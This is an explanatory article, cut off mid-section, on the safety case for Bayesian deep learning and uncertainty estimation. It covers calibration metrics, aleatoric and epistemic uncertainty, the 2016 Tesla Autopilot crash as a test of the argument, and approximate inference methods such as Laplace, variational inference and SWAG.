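# The safety case for Bayesian deep learning and uncertainty estimation, and why its uptake was limited

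## What does it mean for a neural network to know what it does not know?

Bayesian deep learning is a branch of machine learning that builds neural networks that use the rules of probability to estimate how uncertain they are. A neural network is a function with a very large number of adjustable values, called weights. Training sets the weights so that the function's outputs match a collection of examples. Ordinary deep learning produces a single set of weights, called a point estimate, and uses it for every prediction. A Bayesian neural network instead averages the predictions of many plausible sets of weights. From about 2015, a group of researchers argued that safe AI needed something of this kind. Many people studied their methods, but few used them, and the large models that now dominate the field use point estimates.

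Gal (2016) pointed out in *Uncertainty in Deep Learning*, a Cambridge doctoral thesis, that someone who has only a point estimate may be unable to tell a sensible prediction from a random guess. Rudner and Toner (2024), in *Key Concepts in AI Safety*, describe the remedy with a common slogan, systems that "know what they don't know". The slogan refers to behaviour and does not imply self-awareness. The network's stated confidence must match how often it is right, and must also drop on inputs unlike anything in training. A network can easily meet one of these requirements without meeting the other.

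### From scores to probabilities

A network that sorts images into classes first computes one score per class. The softmax function then turns the scores into positive numbers that add up to one:

pₖ = exp(zₖ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

Here zₖ is the score for class k, and the sum runs over all the classes. Scores of 2, 1 and 0 for cat, dog and fox become probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Researchers usually take the largest probability as the network's confidence, as in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017).

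Only the gaps between scores matter, so adding 100 to all three leaves the probabilities unchanged. With two classes, a gap of 2 gives the leading class a probability of 0.88, and a gap of 10 gives it 0.99995. The formula also has no option for "none of the above". Rudner and Toner's example is a postcode reader processing an envelope with a squashed bug on it. The reader must still divide a total probability of one among the ten digits.

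Gal and Ghahramani (2016), in *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*, illustrated this problem with a sketch that has two classes and a single input on the horizontal axis. The training data lie in a band in the middle. A solid curve, the point estimate, gives the score that goes into the softmax. It fits the data inside the band and continues outside it. At a point x\*, far from the band, the softmax of that curve assigns class 1 a probability of 1. Shading around the curve shows the range of other values the function might take. When the whole shaded range goes through the softmax, the probabilities at x\* spread out instead of staying at 1. The point x\* might belong to class 1, but Gal and Ghahramani object to the certainty because nothing in the data supports it.

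The sketch is idealised, but Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, showed that a very common type of network almost always behaves this way. A ReLU network sets negative values inside it to zero, which makes the whole function a patchwork of linear pieces. Arbel, Pitas and colleagues (2023), in *A Primer on Bayesian Neural Networks*, explain that, as a result, the network's confidence gets arbitrarily close to 1 as a training input is multiplied by ever larger numbers. Far enough out, a single linear piece applies, so the gaps between scores grow in proportion to the distance, and the softmax turns these growing gaps into rising confidence. Pixel values have an upper limit, though, so a photograph can only be so far from the training data, and the theorem alone does not settle how confident a network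 will be about an odd one.

### Averaging over weights

Gal and Ghahramani's shaded area has an exact counterpart in Bayesian statistics. Write w for the full list of weights and D for the training data. Bayes' rule then reads:

p(w | D) = p(D | w) × p(w) / p(D)

The prior, p(w), is a probability distribution over weight settings that the designer chooses before seeing any data. The likelihood, p(D | w), measures how probable the observed labels would be if w were the right setting. Dividing by p(D), which is the same product summed over every possible setting, makes the result add up to one. That result, p(w | D), is the posterior: the distribution over weights after seeing the training data. To predict the label y of a new input x, a Bayesian neural network takes an average:

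p(y | x, D) = ∫ p(y | x, w) p(w | D) dw

A Bayesian neural network makes a prediction by multiplying the prediction of each possible weight setting by that setting's posterior probability and adding up the results. Ordinary deep learning uses only the prediction from one setting, p(y | x, ŵ), where ŵ is the setting at which training stopped.

Suppose only two settings fit the data, with posterior probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3. On a familiar image they give class 1 probabilities of 0.95 and 0.93. The weighted average is 0.94, so averaging changes almost nothing. At x\* the first setting gives a gap of 10 in favour of class 1, and the second gives a gap of 10 against it. The softmax probabilities for class 1 are then 0.99995 and 0.00005, and their weighted average is 0.70. A point estimate that used only the first setting would give 0.99995.

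The average fell at x\* only because the two settings disagreed there. Whether the plausible settings of a real network disagree on strange inputs depends on its prior and its architecture, though Arbel and colleagues say such disagreement is to be expected. In practice, nobody can compute p(D) exactly for a modern network, so Bayesian neural networks rely on approximations, and Rudner and Toner point out that any guarantee of accurate uncertainty applies only to the exact calculation.

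### Calibration, and why it is not enough

How would anyone check that a stated confidence is a good one? The usual test is calibration, the agreement between stated confidence and how often the prediction is right. Of 100 predictions at 80% confidence, 80 should be correct. In symbols, Guo and colleagues call a network perfectly calibrated if

P(prediction is correct | confidence = p) = p, for every p between 0 and 1.

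A finite test set has few predictions at any exact value of p, so researchers sort predictions into bins of similar confidence and compute the expected calibration error, or ECE:

ECE = Σₘ (nₘ / n) × |accuracy in bin m − average confidence in bin m|

where nₘ is the number of predictions in bin m and n the total. Take a network that makes 60 predictions at 90% confidence and gets 45 right, and 40 predictions at 60% confidence and gets 24 right. Accuracy in the first bin is 75%, a gap of 0.15. In the second it is 60%, no gap at all. The ECE is 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.09. For high-risk uses Guo and colleagues also define a maximum calibration error, the largest gap in any bin, which here is 0.15.

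A forecaster can be perfectly calibrated and still be useless. In *Calibeating*, Foster and Hart (2022) imagine a place where it rains every other day. One forecaster announces 100% on the wet days and 0% on the dry ones, while another announces 50% every day. Both are calibrated, since it rains on half of the days with a 50% forecast. They also cite a 1998 theorem by Foster and Vohra that a forecaster can guarantee calibration whatever the weather does, so being calibrated doesn't prove expertise. Similarly, Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) note in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* that a classifier which returns the overall class frequencies for every input is perfectly calibrated but uninformative.

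The Brier score distinguishes the two forecasters. It is the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, counting rain as 1 and no rain as 0, so lower is better. The first forecaster scores 0, and the second, who always announces 50%, scores 0.25. Foster and Hart split the score into a calibration part and a refinement part, where refinement measures how mixed the days are that share a forecast. A third forecaster, who announces 75% on the wet days and 25% on the dry ones, fails the calibration test but scores only 0.0625, all of it calibration error. Relabelling 75% as 100% and 25% as 0% would remove that error entirely, whereas no relabelling would lower the second forecaster's score.

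Unlike ECE, the Brier score is a proper scoring rule, which means a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting the probability she believes. If rain has probability q and she announces x, her expected score is (x − q)² + q(1 − q), which is smallest only at x = q. Because this minimum is unique, the rule is *strictly* proper. The other standard example in *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (2023) is the logarithmic score, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the forecast gave to the actual outcome. Its sum over a dataset, with the sign reversed, is the log-likelihood.

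The Brier and logarithmic scores penalise confident mistakes differently. If an event happens after a forecast of 1%, the Brier penalty is 0.980 and the logarithmic penalty is 4.6. After a forecast of 0.01%, the Brier penalty rises only to 0.9998, while the logarithmic penalty doubles to 9.2. Ovadia and colleagues list as drawbacks that the logarithmic score can overemphasise very small probabilities and that the Brier score is insensitive to rare events.

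Classifiers usually train on the logarithmic score, called cross-entropy loss in this setting, but they can still come out miscalibrated. The true probabilities give the best average score on fresh data, whereas training uses a fixed set of examples. Guo and colleagues observe that once a network classifies nearly all of its training examples correctly, training can still lower the loss by raising the network's confidence. In one of their runs on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes, error on the test images fell from 29% to 27% while the logarithmic score on those images got worse.

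### Two kinds of uncertainty

A model's confidence of 60% can have different causes. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from noise or ambiguity in the data, and more training data does not remove it. Epistemic uncertainty comes from the model's lack of knowledge, and more data can reduce it. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) is an introduction to this distinction and links its growing importance partly to safety requirements.

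In the best-known illustration, from Kendall and Gal's *What Uncertainties Do We Need in Bayesian Deep Learning for Computer Vision?* (2017), a network labelled every pixel of a street scene as road, footpath, car and so on. Aleatoric uncertainty was high along the edges of objects, which the textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) attributes to errors people tended to make there when labelling the training images by hand. In one image the network failed to mark out a footpath, and there the epistemic uncertainty was high but the aleatoric uncertainty was not. According to the textbook, the likely reason is that the training images contained no similar pavement. More images of such pavement should help the network recognise the footpath, but more images with the same labelling errors will not help it at the edges.

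Researchers usually separate aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty using entropy, a measure of how spread out a probability distribution is. The entropy of the averaged prediction is the total uncertainty. The average entropy of the individual weight settings' predictions counts as aleatoric, and the remainder, which reflects how far the settings disagree, counts as epistemic. If two equally probable settings both give 50%, the total is one bit and all of it is aleatoric. If one gives 100% and the other 0%, the total is still one bit, but all of it is epistemic.

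A good deal of recent work questions whether the distinction between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty is clear. A coin toss normally counts as aleatoric, but *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) points out that someone who knew the coin's full physical state could predict the result better than chance, so the label depends on the model of the situation. Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025), in *Position*, found definitions in the literature that contradict each other. For example, if a learner has two possible models left, one giving a probability of 100% and the other 0%, its epistemic uncertainty is at its maximum when defined as disagreement between models, but close to its minimum when defined as the number of models still possible.

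The two kinds of uncertainty are also hard to measure separately. Kirchhof and colleagues cite experiments by Mucsányi and colleagues in which estimates of the two had rank correlations between 0.8 and 0.999 across many methods. When two estimates rank inputs almost identically, an engineer can learn little from them about which inputs need more data. Wizgall, Tirpitz and colleagues (2026), in *A Ground-Truth Framework for Uncertainty Disentanglement with Posterior Risk*, still find no universally accepted definition, but have built 13 datasets with known posteriors so that others can check estimates against correct values. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) goes further and proposes dropping the distinction and deriving measures of uncertainty from the decision at hand and the consequences of getting it wrong.

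For safety, the most telling objection is probably a small construction in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026). There are two possible inputs, 0 and 1. All the training data come from input 0, where the labels are fair coin flips, while a hidden bit fixes the label at input 1. The entropy measure classes all the uncertainty about the label at input 1 as epistemic, yet more data from input 0 cannot reduce it, while a single observation at input 1 removes it. Young therefore splits epistemic uncertainty into a part that more of the same data can reduce and a part that only data from elsewhere can. The old distinction is still useful for asking whether more data would help, provided one also asks where the data would come from.

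### Unfamiliar inputs and the option to abstain

Deployed systems regularly face distribution shift, a change between the data a model was trained on and the data it receives in use. Rudner and Toner give the example of a self-driving car trained on the roads of San Francisco that then has to drive through a Boston winter. An out-of-distribution (OOD) input is of a type that does not appear in the training data at all.

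Ovadia and colleagues distinguish between altered inputs that still belong to one of the classifier's classes and inputs that belong to none of them. A rotated handwritten 7 is still a 7, so a tester can check whether a digit classifier's confidence falls in step with its accuracy. If the same classifier is shown a letter, none of its ten answers is right, so calibration over the ten classes has no meaning and the tester can only check whether the confidence is low.

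What to do when the network's confidence is low is a separate choice. The simplest policy is abstention, which means accepting the network's answer when its confidence is above a fixed threshold and declining to answer when it is below. Ruggieri and Pugnana, in *Things Machine Learning Models Know That They Don’t Know*, survey the options, which include giving no output, deferring to another model or a human expert, and informing the user. Gal and Ghahramani give the example of a post office, where a person could read the postcodes for which the network's uncertainty is high.

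The confidence threshold should depend on how bad a wrong answer is compared with a referral to a human. Suppose a wrong answer has a loss of 10, a referral has a loss of 2 and a right answer has a loss of 0. Answering at confidence p then has an average loss of 10 × (1 − p), which is less than 2 when p is above 0.8. So the network should answer when its confidence is above 80% and refer the other cases.

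The rule depends on accurate confidences. In the ECE example of 100 predictions, the network answers the 60 cases at 90% confidence and makes 15 mistakes, at a cost of 150. It refers the other 40 to the human, at a cost of 80. The total of 230 is less than the 310 it would cost to answer everything, but more than the 200 it would cost to send all 100 cases to the human. If the stated confidence for the first group had matched its true accuracy of 75%, that group would also have fallen below the threshold, and the operator would have learned that the network is not worth using at these costs. Recalibrating on past cases can correct that kind of error. It helps much less with x\* in Gal and Ghahramani's sketch, where the point estimate gives a probability of 1 and clears any threshold.

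## Who argued that safe AI needs uncertainty estimates, and on what grounds?

Advocates of Bayesian deep learning claimed that a safe AI system has to recognise when it is likely to be wrong, and that Bayesian methods are the right way to give it that ability. Safety researchers at many institutions made the first claim, but the second came largely from one university.

*Probabilistic Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence*, a 2015 review in *Nature* by the Cambridge professor Zoubin Ghahramani, presented probability theory as the framework for machines that learn from data. When Ghahramani lectured at the University of Oxford in 2017, his host credited him with leading the idea that accurate predictions are not enough and that researchers must also quantify uncertainty. Gal was his doctoral student, according to Gal's University of Oxford biography, and the first chapter of Gal's 2016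 thesis discussed practical, near-term AI safety. Gal also had reasons besides safety. According to his slides for a 2017 talk, which the University of Oxford hosts, uncertainty estimates show where a black box is failing, might reveal deliberate attacks, and save labelling effort because experts need to label only the cases the model is uncertain about.

Alex Kendall, another Cambridge researcher and a co-founder of the self-driving company Wayve, made the Bayesian claim most bluntly in the title of a 2017 blog post, *Deep Learning Is Not Good Enough, We Need Bayesian Deep Learning for Safe AI*. He repeated it for self-driving cars in conference slides the same year. The slides accompanied *Concrete Problems for Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (2017), a paper by McAllister, Gal and five other Cambridge researchers, which contains the most detailed version of the argument.

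The paper's title echoes Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, who were working at Google Brain, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley. One of their five problems was distribution shift. Their running example is a cleaning robot that learns its methods in an office and then uses them on a factory floor, where they may be dangerous. They worried most about bad decisions that are "silent and unpredictable", and their real example was a speech recogniser that had trained on clean recordings and was often highly confident in its mistakes on noisy ones. They wanted systems that recognise their own ignorance, but they did not make this depend on Bayesian methods. (They also suggested making an agent uncertain about its reward function, which is uncertainty about goals and a separate idea.)

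Jacob Steinhardt and John Schulman, who also co-wrote that paper, joined Dan Hendrycks and Nicholas Carlini in writing *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (2021). It lists detecting anomalous inputs and calibrating stated confidence under monitoring, one of its four research areas. Rudner and Toner's 2024 brief for CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, brought the case for uncertainty estimates to policymakers. They imagine a chatbot that shows a confidence score beside each answer and a car that sounds an alarm in a situation it cannot handle. They hope such systems would be useful where they perform well and harmless where they do not, but they call the problem open. In the same year, Papamarkou and colleagues restated the case for using Bayesian methods in large-scale AI. *Bridging Distribution Shift and AI Safety* (2025) matched specific causes of distribution shift to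 specific safety problems, hoping to bring the two research communities closer together.

### The argument in premises

These authors did not number their premises, but most of them rely on something like this:

1. Networks in use receive inputs unlike their training data.
2. On some of those inputs they are wrong and highly confident.
3. A good uncertainty estimate would be high on those inputs.
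4. A person or a planning program would get the warning in time and act on it sensibly.
5. So harm would fall.

The first four claims are empirical, though some are much less certain than others. Hardly anyone disputes that networks meet unfamiliar inputs. Hein and colleagues' theorem supports the claim about confident errors, but only experiments can show how often such errors happen on inputs a camera or microphone would pick up. Even an exact Bayesian calculation gives a reliable uncertainty estimate only if the prior and model are right. Research on networks cannot show whether drivers, doctors or braking software will respond well to a warning.

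Kendall and Gal offered direct evidence that epistemic uncertainty rises on unfamiliar inputs. They trained a network to estimate depth from single photographs of outdoor scenes, approximating the posterior by switching off random parts of the network and comparing the outputs. The average epistemic variance was 2.78 on new photographs from the same collection and 4.87 on indoor photographs from a different one. When they trained on a quarter of the data, the two figures rose to 7.73 and 15.0. The aleatoric variance, which measures noise in the data, stayed between 0.39 and 0.51 throughout, so it would not have revealed the change from outdoor to indoor scenes.

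The result is encouraging, but it doesn't fully support the argument. Kendall and Gal give no error figures for the indoor photographs, so these averages do not show that the network was most uncertain where it was most wrong. The same variance can also mean different things in different networks. The network trained on a quarter of the data was more uncertain about familiar scenes (7.73) than the one trained on all the data was about unfamiliar scenes (4.87), so an engineer would have to choose a new alarm threshold for each network.

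Unfamiliarity can also be a poor guide to danger. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that the joint distribution of inputs and labels, P(x, y), can differ between training and use while the distribution of inputs alone, P(x), stays the same. Suppose a bank trains a network to predict which borrowers will repay, and then a recession begins. The applicants may look just like the earlier ones, yet fewer of them repay. A network that becomes uncertain only when applicants look strange would not become uncertain here. An input can also be new in ways that don't matter, such as a car in an unusual shade of green, and a warning about it is a false alarm.

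The argument as listed doesn't account for false alarms. Warnings reduce harm only if they prevent more than they cause, and a car that brakes hard on a motorway for no reason is also dangerous. McAllister and colleagues acknowledge a version of this problem when they note that a car designed only to avoid collisions would never move.

### The intersection example

McAllister and colleagues' central example is a hypothetical self-driving car approaching an intersection, where an oncoming car is about to turn across its path. The self-driving software has three components in a row. Perception identifies what is around the car, prediction estimates what other road users will do, and decision chooses how to drive.

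The perception component detects the oncoming car but misses that it is in the turning lane with its indicator flashing. In the ordinary deep learning version, each component passes on a single answer. The prediction component receives "a car, going straight" and does not predict a turn, so the decision component keeps the vehicle moving and it crashes. In the Bayesian version, the perception component may have the same wrong best guess, but it passes on probabilities for the car's existence, its lane and its indicator. The prediction component uses them to compute the probability that the car will block the way. The decision component then takes the possible movements into account and slows the vehicle down.

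McAllister and colleagues give no numbers, but invented ones can illustrate their example. Suppose the perception system assigns a probability of 0.3 to another car being in the turning lane. Cars in that lane turn 90% of the time, and cars in the other lane turn 0.1% of the time. The probability of a turn is then 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.001, or about 0.27. If a crash has a loss of 1,000 and braking has a loss of 5, driving on has an expected loss of 271, so the self-driving car should brake. If the perception system had passed on only its best guess about the lane, the probability of a turn would have been 0.001 and the expected loss 1, so the self-driving car would have driven on.

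Now suppose the perception system passes on probabilities but is overconfident, assigning only 0.001 to the turning lane. The probability of a turn is then about 0.0019 and the expected loss from driving on is 1.9, so the car still drives on. Passing on probabilities helps only if they reflect enough uncertainty.

The example contrasts hard decisions with probabilities, but an ordinary network already produces probabilities through its softmax. If an ordinary network had given the turning lane a probability of 0.3, passing that number on would have prevented the crash just as well. The example supports Bayesian deep learning only if the ordinary network would have been overconfident and the Bayesian network would not. McAllister and colleagues believe this, but they assume it in the example rather than demonstrate it.

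They also considered ensembles, in which several networks make predictions together, but preferred Bayesian methods for two reasons. An ensemble's uncertainties "cannot necessarily be combined together in a meaningful way", which a chain of components requires, and they may be the wrong type of uncertainty for safety. This preference rests on the view, for which they cite a textbook on decision theory, that a rational agent must be Bayesian in its beliefs. If every component follows the rules of probability, one component's output can serve as the next one's input without special conversion.

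That is a good reason to want components that exchange probabilities, but a weaker one for rejecting ensembles. McAllister and colleagues suggest passing uncertainty along as a set of samples from the perception system's output distribution, and an engineer could do much the same with the predictions of an ensemble's members. The method they recommend, switching off random parts of a network, is also approximate. They warn that existing approximations can understate uncertainty and that errors may accumulate along the chain. They also leave much of the chain unbuilt. As far as they knew, nobody had studied how a prediction component should use uncertainty about its inputs, and passing on samples was of limited use in real time.

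### The crash of May 2016

On 7 May 2016, near Williston, Florida, an oncoming truck turned left across the path of a Tesla Model S. The car hit the side of the truck's trailer at 74 mph and passed underneath, killing the driver. The driver was using Autopilot, which combined automatic steering within the lane with cruise control that keeps its distance from the vehicle ahead.

Kendall's post begins with this crash, which Kendall and Gal said real-time Bayesian deep learning tools could have averted. Kendall and Gal, like McAllister and colleagues, wrote that the perception system confused the white side of the trailer with bright sky. That account goes back to Tesla, which said in a statement quoted by The Next Web (2016) that the software and the driver had both missed the trailer's white side "against a brightly lit sky". Kendall's post credits the manufacturer, but the two papers cite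 an investigation by NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, whose closing report, *ODI Resume* (2017), does not mention the sky. Tesla's wording is also weaker than the papers', because a system can fail to notice a trailer without classifying it as sky.

NHTSA gave a more mundane explanation. The car's automatic emergency braking was designed for rear-end collisions and acted only when the camera and radar agreed. The camera system classified vehicles using a large set of rear-end images, so the side of a trailer was not a "true" target for it. The radar was meant to detect vehicles travelling in the same direction as the car. NHTSA asked a dozen manufacturers, and none reported that its braking systems up to the 2016 model year were designed for crossing traffic. In track tests, neither a Tesla nor a comparable Mercedes responded effectively to a target crossing its path.

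Federal accident investigators came to the same view in the NTSB's *Collision Between a Car Operating With Automated Vehicle Control Systems* (2017), concluding that the car's system "was not designed to, and did not, identify the truck". They found no record that it had detected any object, and a witness told them that sun glare was not a problem. They gave the probable cause as the truck driver's failure to give way, combined with the car driver's inattention due to overreliance on the automation. Autopilot's design contributed by letting the car driver disengage for long periods. During the 37 minutes that Autopilot was on, it detected his hands on the wheel for a total of 25 seconds.

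It is unclear whether an uncertainty estimate would have changed the outcome. The trailer counts as an unfamiliar input, since the camera system had no proper category for it. It is less clear that the system made a confident error, because a detector can miss an object without assigning a high probability to "clear road". Nobody can now check by running a Bayesian network on the camera's input, because none of the images the NTSB recovered from the car related to the crash.

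Even if the camera's software had been highly uncertain about the white shape ahead, the braking system would still have required confirmation from the radar. Its designers had a reason for this, since NHTSA notes that these systems classify objects in a way meant to avoid unnecessary braking. To use the uncertainty, Tesla would have needed a braking policy that slows the car for things it cannot identify, and would have had to accept more unnecessary braking.

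The warning could have gone to the driver instead, and the record offers the advocates some support here. Autopilot showed him seven visual reminders to hold the wheel during the trip and followed six of them with a chime. It never reached the second, louder chime, so he must have responded each time. An alarm as the trailer came into view might well have made him look up. He had up to 10.4 seconds by the NTSB's calculation and at least seven by NHTSA's. But by NHTSA's description of the alerts, the louder chime came ten seconds after the first, so his earlier responses might have taken almost that long. The NTSB also points out that a driver can touch the wheel without looking at the road.

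Computing the estimate would have used up much of that time. Kendall and Gal's network took 150 milliseconds to process an image on a powerful graphics card, and their epistemic estimate, which required 50 passes, often made it 50 times slower. That is 7.5 seconds per image, during which a car at 74 mph covers more than 800 feet. The drivers could first see each other from 1,132 feet away. Kendall and Gal left finding a real-time method to future research. Kendall also gave the lack of one as a reason Bayesian deep learning was not yet used in robots, along with the lack of benchmarks and the crudeness of the approximations.

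Adding an uncertainty estimate to the car as Tesla had built it would therefore probably have changed nothing. The estimate might have saved the driver if the car had also had a different braking policy, a suitable alarm and a much faster method of estimating uncertainty.

The crash is also an odd choice of example because the manufacturers already knew that their systems could not handle crossing traffic, whereas uncertainty estimates are most valuable in situations that designers did not foresee. Tesla told drivers in the owner's manual to use automatic steering only on highways and limited-access roads, but the software let them switch it on elsewhere. The NTSB recommended that manufacturers restrict such systems to the conditions they were designed for and develop better ways to check that drivers are paying attention. Tesla's software could already identify the type of road from satellite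 positioning and map data, so a simple rule could have kept Autopilot off on roads with crossing traffic, without a Bayesian posterior. In March 2019, another Tesla using partial automation went under a semitrailer in Delray Beach, Florida, as described in the NTSB's *Collision Between Car Operating with Partial Driving Automation and Truck-Tractor Semitrailer*.

Kendall's post has a second example, which suits the argument better. In 2015 an image classification system labelled two African Americans as gorillas. Nobody has shown that a Bayesian network would have been uncertain about that photograph. If it had been, the software could have left the photograph unlabelled, which would have done almost no harm and wouldn't have required anyone to react within seconds.

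## How do Bayesian neural networks estimate uncertainty, and what does it cost?

Practical methods for building Bayesian neural networks replace the exact posterior with an approximation that is easier to work with. Most of these approximations build on three papers published in 1992 and 1993.

MacKay (1992), in *A Practical Bayesian Framework for Backpropagation Networks*, trained a network in the ordinary way, then used the shape of the posterior around the final weights to put error bars on the weights and outputs, a method called the Laplace approximation. Arbel and colleagues report that MacKay's networks were highly uncertain in regions without training data, which is the behaviour the safety argument depends on.

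In *Keeping Neural Networks Simple by Minimizing the Description Length of the Weights* (1993), Hinton and van Camp wanted to prevent overfitting rather than measure uncertainty. They gave every weight a mean and a variance, adjusted both during training, and penalised precise weights because they take more bits to describe. They tested the method on predicting the effectiveness of peptide molecules, using a network with 521 weights and only 105 training examples. Its squared error on new molecules was 0.286 times that of always guessing the average, compared with 0.967 for the same network with exact, unpenalised weights. Weight decay, an ordinary penalty on large weights, reached 0.317, so most of the improvement did not require a distribution over weights. Hinton and van Camp also called it "a serious embarrassment" that the solution that scored best on their own criterion predicted no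 better than guessing the average.

The third approach, from Neal's *Bayesian Learning via Stochastic Dynamics*, was to sample from the posterior by simulating a moving system that visits each region of weight space in proportion to its posterior probability. His 1995 thesis, *Bayesian Learning for Neural Networks*, reported good results from large networks on small datasets. Hinton and van Camp thought sampling was the closest anyone could get to the ideal Bayesian method, because it makes no simplifying assumption about the posterior's shape, but it was slow.

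### Why the exact average is out of reach

The average is taken over every possible weight setting. Trying ten values for each of Hinton and van Camp's 521 weights would mean checking 10⁵²¹ settings against the training data. Random draws from the prior don't help much, because nearly all of them fit the data badly. For a linear model with Gaussian noise, a formula gives the average directly, but a network's output depends on its weights in too complicated a way for such a formula. Antorán Cabiscol (2024), in *Scalable Bayesian Inference in the Era of Deep Learning*, describes Bayesian inference as scoring hypotheses by how well they agree with the data, and says that a modern network has too many hypotheses to score.

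The posterior also has many separate peaks. Some of them represent the same function. Swapping two hidden units in a layer, along with all their connections, doesn't change what the network computes, so a layer of four units has 24 equivalent versions of every weight setting, and a method needs to cover only one of them. Other peaks represent different functions that fit the training data about equally well. A method that misses these peaks also misses how much the functions disagree on unfamiliar inputs.

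### The Laplace approximation

The modern version starts with a trained network. If training included weight decay, the final weights ŵ sit at a peak of the posterior under a Gaussian prior. Close to the peak, the logarithm of the posterior looks like an upside-down bowl, and a matrix of second derivatives, A, measures how steep the bowl is in each direction:

A = −∇∇ log [p(D | w) p(w)], evaluated at w = ŵ

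p(w | D) ≈ N(ŵ, A⁻¹)

The second line is a Gaussian distribution centred on ŵ. With only one weight, a curvature of 100 would give a standard deviation of 0.1, and a curvature of 4 would give 0.5. To make a prediction, one draws several weight settings from the Gaussian and averages their outputs.

Training doesn't change, and the extra calculation afterwards takes about as much computation as a few more passes through the training data, according to Papamarkou and colleagues. The difficulty is the size of A, which has a row and a column for every weight. For ResNet-50, an image classifier with 25 million weights, A has about 6 × 10¹⁴ entries, which take up 2.5 petabytes at four bytes each. The time to invert the matrix grows with the cube of the number of weights. Engineers therefore keep only the diagonal or a few blocks of A, or treat only the last layer as uncertain.

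A last layer that connects 512 features to 10 classes has 5,130 weights, and its full matrix takes only about 105 megabytes. But the weights in the earlier layers are still point estimates. If those layers turn a strange image into ordinary-looking features, the last layer will assign the image about as much uncertainty as it would an ordinary one.

Papamarkou and colleagues list other weaknesses. The Gaussian covers only one peak, and it changes with the choice of parameters used to describe the same network, which a proper probability distribution should not do. It can fit poorly even near the peak, so that sampled weights give predictions that are too uncertain. Replacing the network with a linear approximation around ŵ reduces that last problem.

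The Laplace approximation takes little computation and works on networks people have already trained. Daxberger, Kristiadi and colleagues (2021) call it arguably the simplest family of approximations, but observe that it was less popular than variational methods or deep ensembles, which average the predictions of several separately trained networks. They suspected that people assumed it was computationally demanding and hard to implement, and they released a software package that applies it automatically.

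### Variational inference

Hinton and van Camp's method is an early case of variational inference, which picks a simple family of distributions q(w) and searches it for the member closest to the posterior. The usual family gives each weight its own independent Gaussian, with mean μ and standard deviation σ. Training maximises the evidence lower bound, or ELBO:

ELBO(q) = E_q[log p(D | w)] − KL(q ‖ p(w))

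The first term is the average log-likelihood of the training data when the weights are drawn from q. The second, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much q differs from the prior. Raising the ELBO moves q toward the posterior, even though the posterior does not appear in the formula, because log p(D) equals the ELBO plus the divergence of q from the posterior. Since log p(D) does not depend on q, any increase in the ELBO lowers that divergence by the same amount, without computing p(D).

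Each training step draws random noise ε for each weight, sets w = μ + σε, runs the network, and adjusts μ and σ to improve the ELBO. If the prior for a weight has mean 0 and standard deviation 1, a weight with mean 0.5 and standard deviation 0.1 has a penalty of 1.93. Widening the standard deviation to 0.5 reduces the penalty to 0.44. Training narrows a weight's distribution only if this improves the fit by more than it increases the penalty.

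Variational inference took a long time to work beyond small networks. Graves's *Practical Variational Inference for Neural Networks* (2011) offered a version for most types of network, while earlier versions had suited only a few simple architectures. Arbel and colleagues say that Bayes by Backprop, which Blundell and colleagues introduced in 2015, performed about as well as networks trained with dropout. But it needed twice as many trainable parameters, because every weight has a variance as well as a mean. Variational networks also take longer to train, and tuning their settings is tedious.

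The independence assumption tends to make the uncertainty too small. If the data largely determine the sum of two weights but barely constrain either one alone, the posterior is a long, narrow ridge. An independent Gaussian cannot tilt to follow the ridge, and the divergence heavily penalises any probability placed off it, so the fitted Gaussian shrinks to fit inside. If each weight has a true standard deviation of 1 and their correlation is −0.95, the best independent Gaussian gives each a standard deviation of only 0.31.

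Farquhar (2022), in *Understanding Approximation for Bayesian Inference in Neural Networks*, a thesis that Gal supervised, argues that treating weights as independent matters less in deep networks. Multiplying several layers of independent weights produces combined effects that are not independent, and a network with three sufficiently wide layers can in principle express any distribution over predictions. Farquhar attributes some of the method's poor record to optimisation instead. In a space of many dimensions, almost all samples from a Gaussian lie in a thin shell far from the mean. With a million weights and a standard deviation of 0.1, the typical distance is 100. These scattered samples make the training signal noisy, so Farquhar proposes a modified distribution whose samples stay closer to the mean.

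### Sampling during training

Neal's sampler needs the gradient over the whole training set at every step, which is very expensive with millions of examples. Welling and Teh found a cheaper version in 2011. Ordinary training already moves the weights using gradients from small random batches of data, and their method, stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics, adds noise of the right size to each move:

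w ← w + (η/2) × ∇ log [p(D | w) p(w)] + √η × ξ

Here η is the step size, ξ is standard Gaussian noise, and a small batch of data provides an estimate of the gradient. The noise keeps the weights moving instead of settling near a peak of the posterior. If the steps are small and the run is long enough, the weights visit each setting roughly in proportion to its posterior probability. The engineer saves copies of the network during the run and averages their predictions.

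A sampling run can spend all its time around one peak of the posterior, so it may not be long enough to reach the others. Zhang and colleagues tried to fix this by alternating between large steps, which move the weights to a new peak, and small steps, which explore it. Papamarkou and colleagues still consider sampling methods computationally demanding for deep learning, because a run has to explore the posterior and not just find a good point in it.

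SWAG, which Maddox and colleagues published in 2019, avoids computing A and takes little more computation than standard training. Near the end of ordinary training, it changes the learning-rate schedule so that the weights keep moving, and records them at intervals. It then fits a Gaussian, using the average of the recorded weights as the mean and their spread to set the variances. Like Laplace, it describes only the region around a single peak.

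### Monte Carlo dropout

The method that spread fastest uses dropout, already a common way to prevent overfitting, without changing how networks that use it are trained. Dropout randomly switches off some of the network's units on each training example, which discourages the network from relying too heavily on any one of them. At prediction time, engineers normally switch every unit back on and scale the weights to compensate. Gal and Ghahramani proposed leaving dropout on and running the same input through the network several times.

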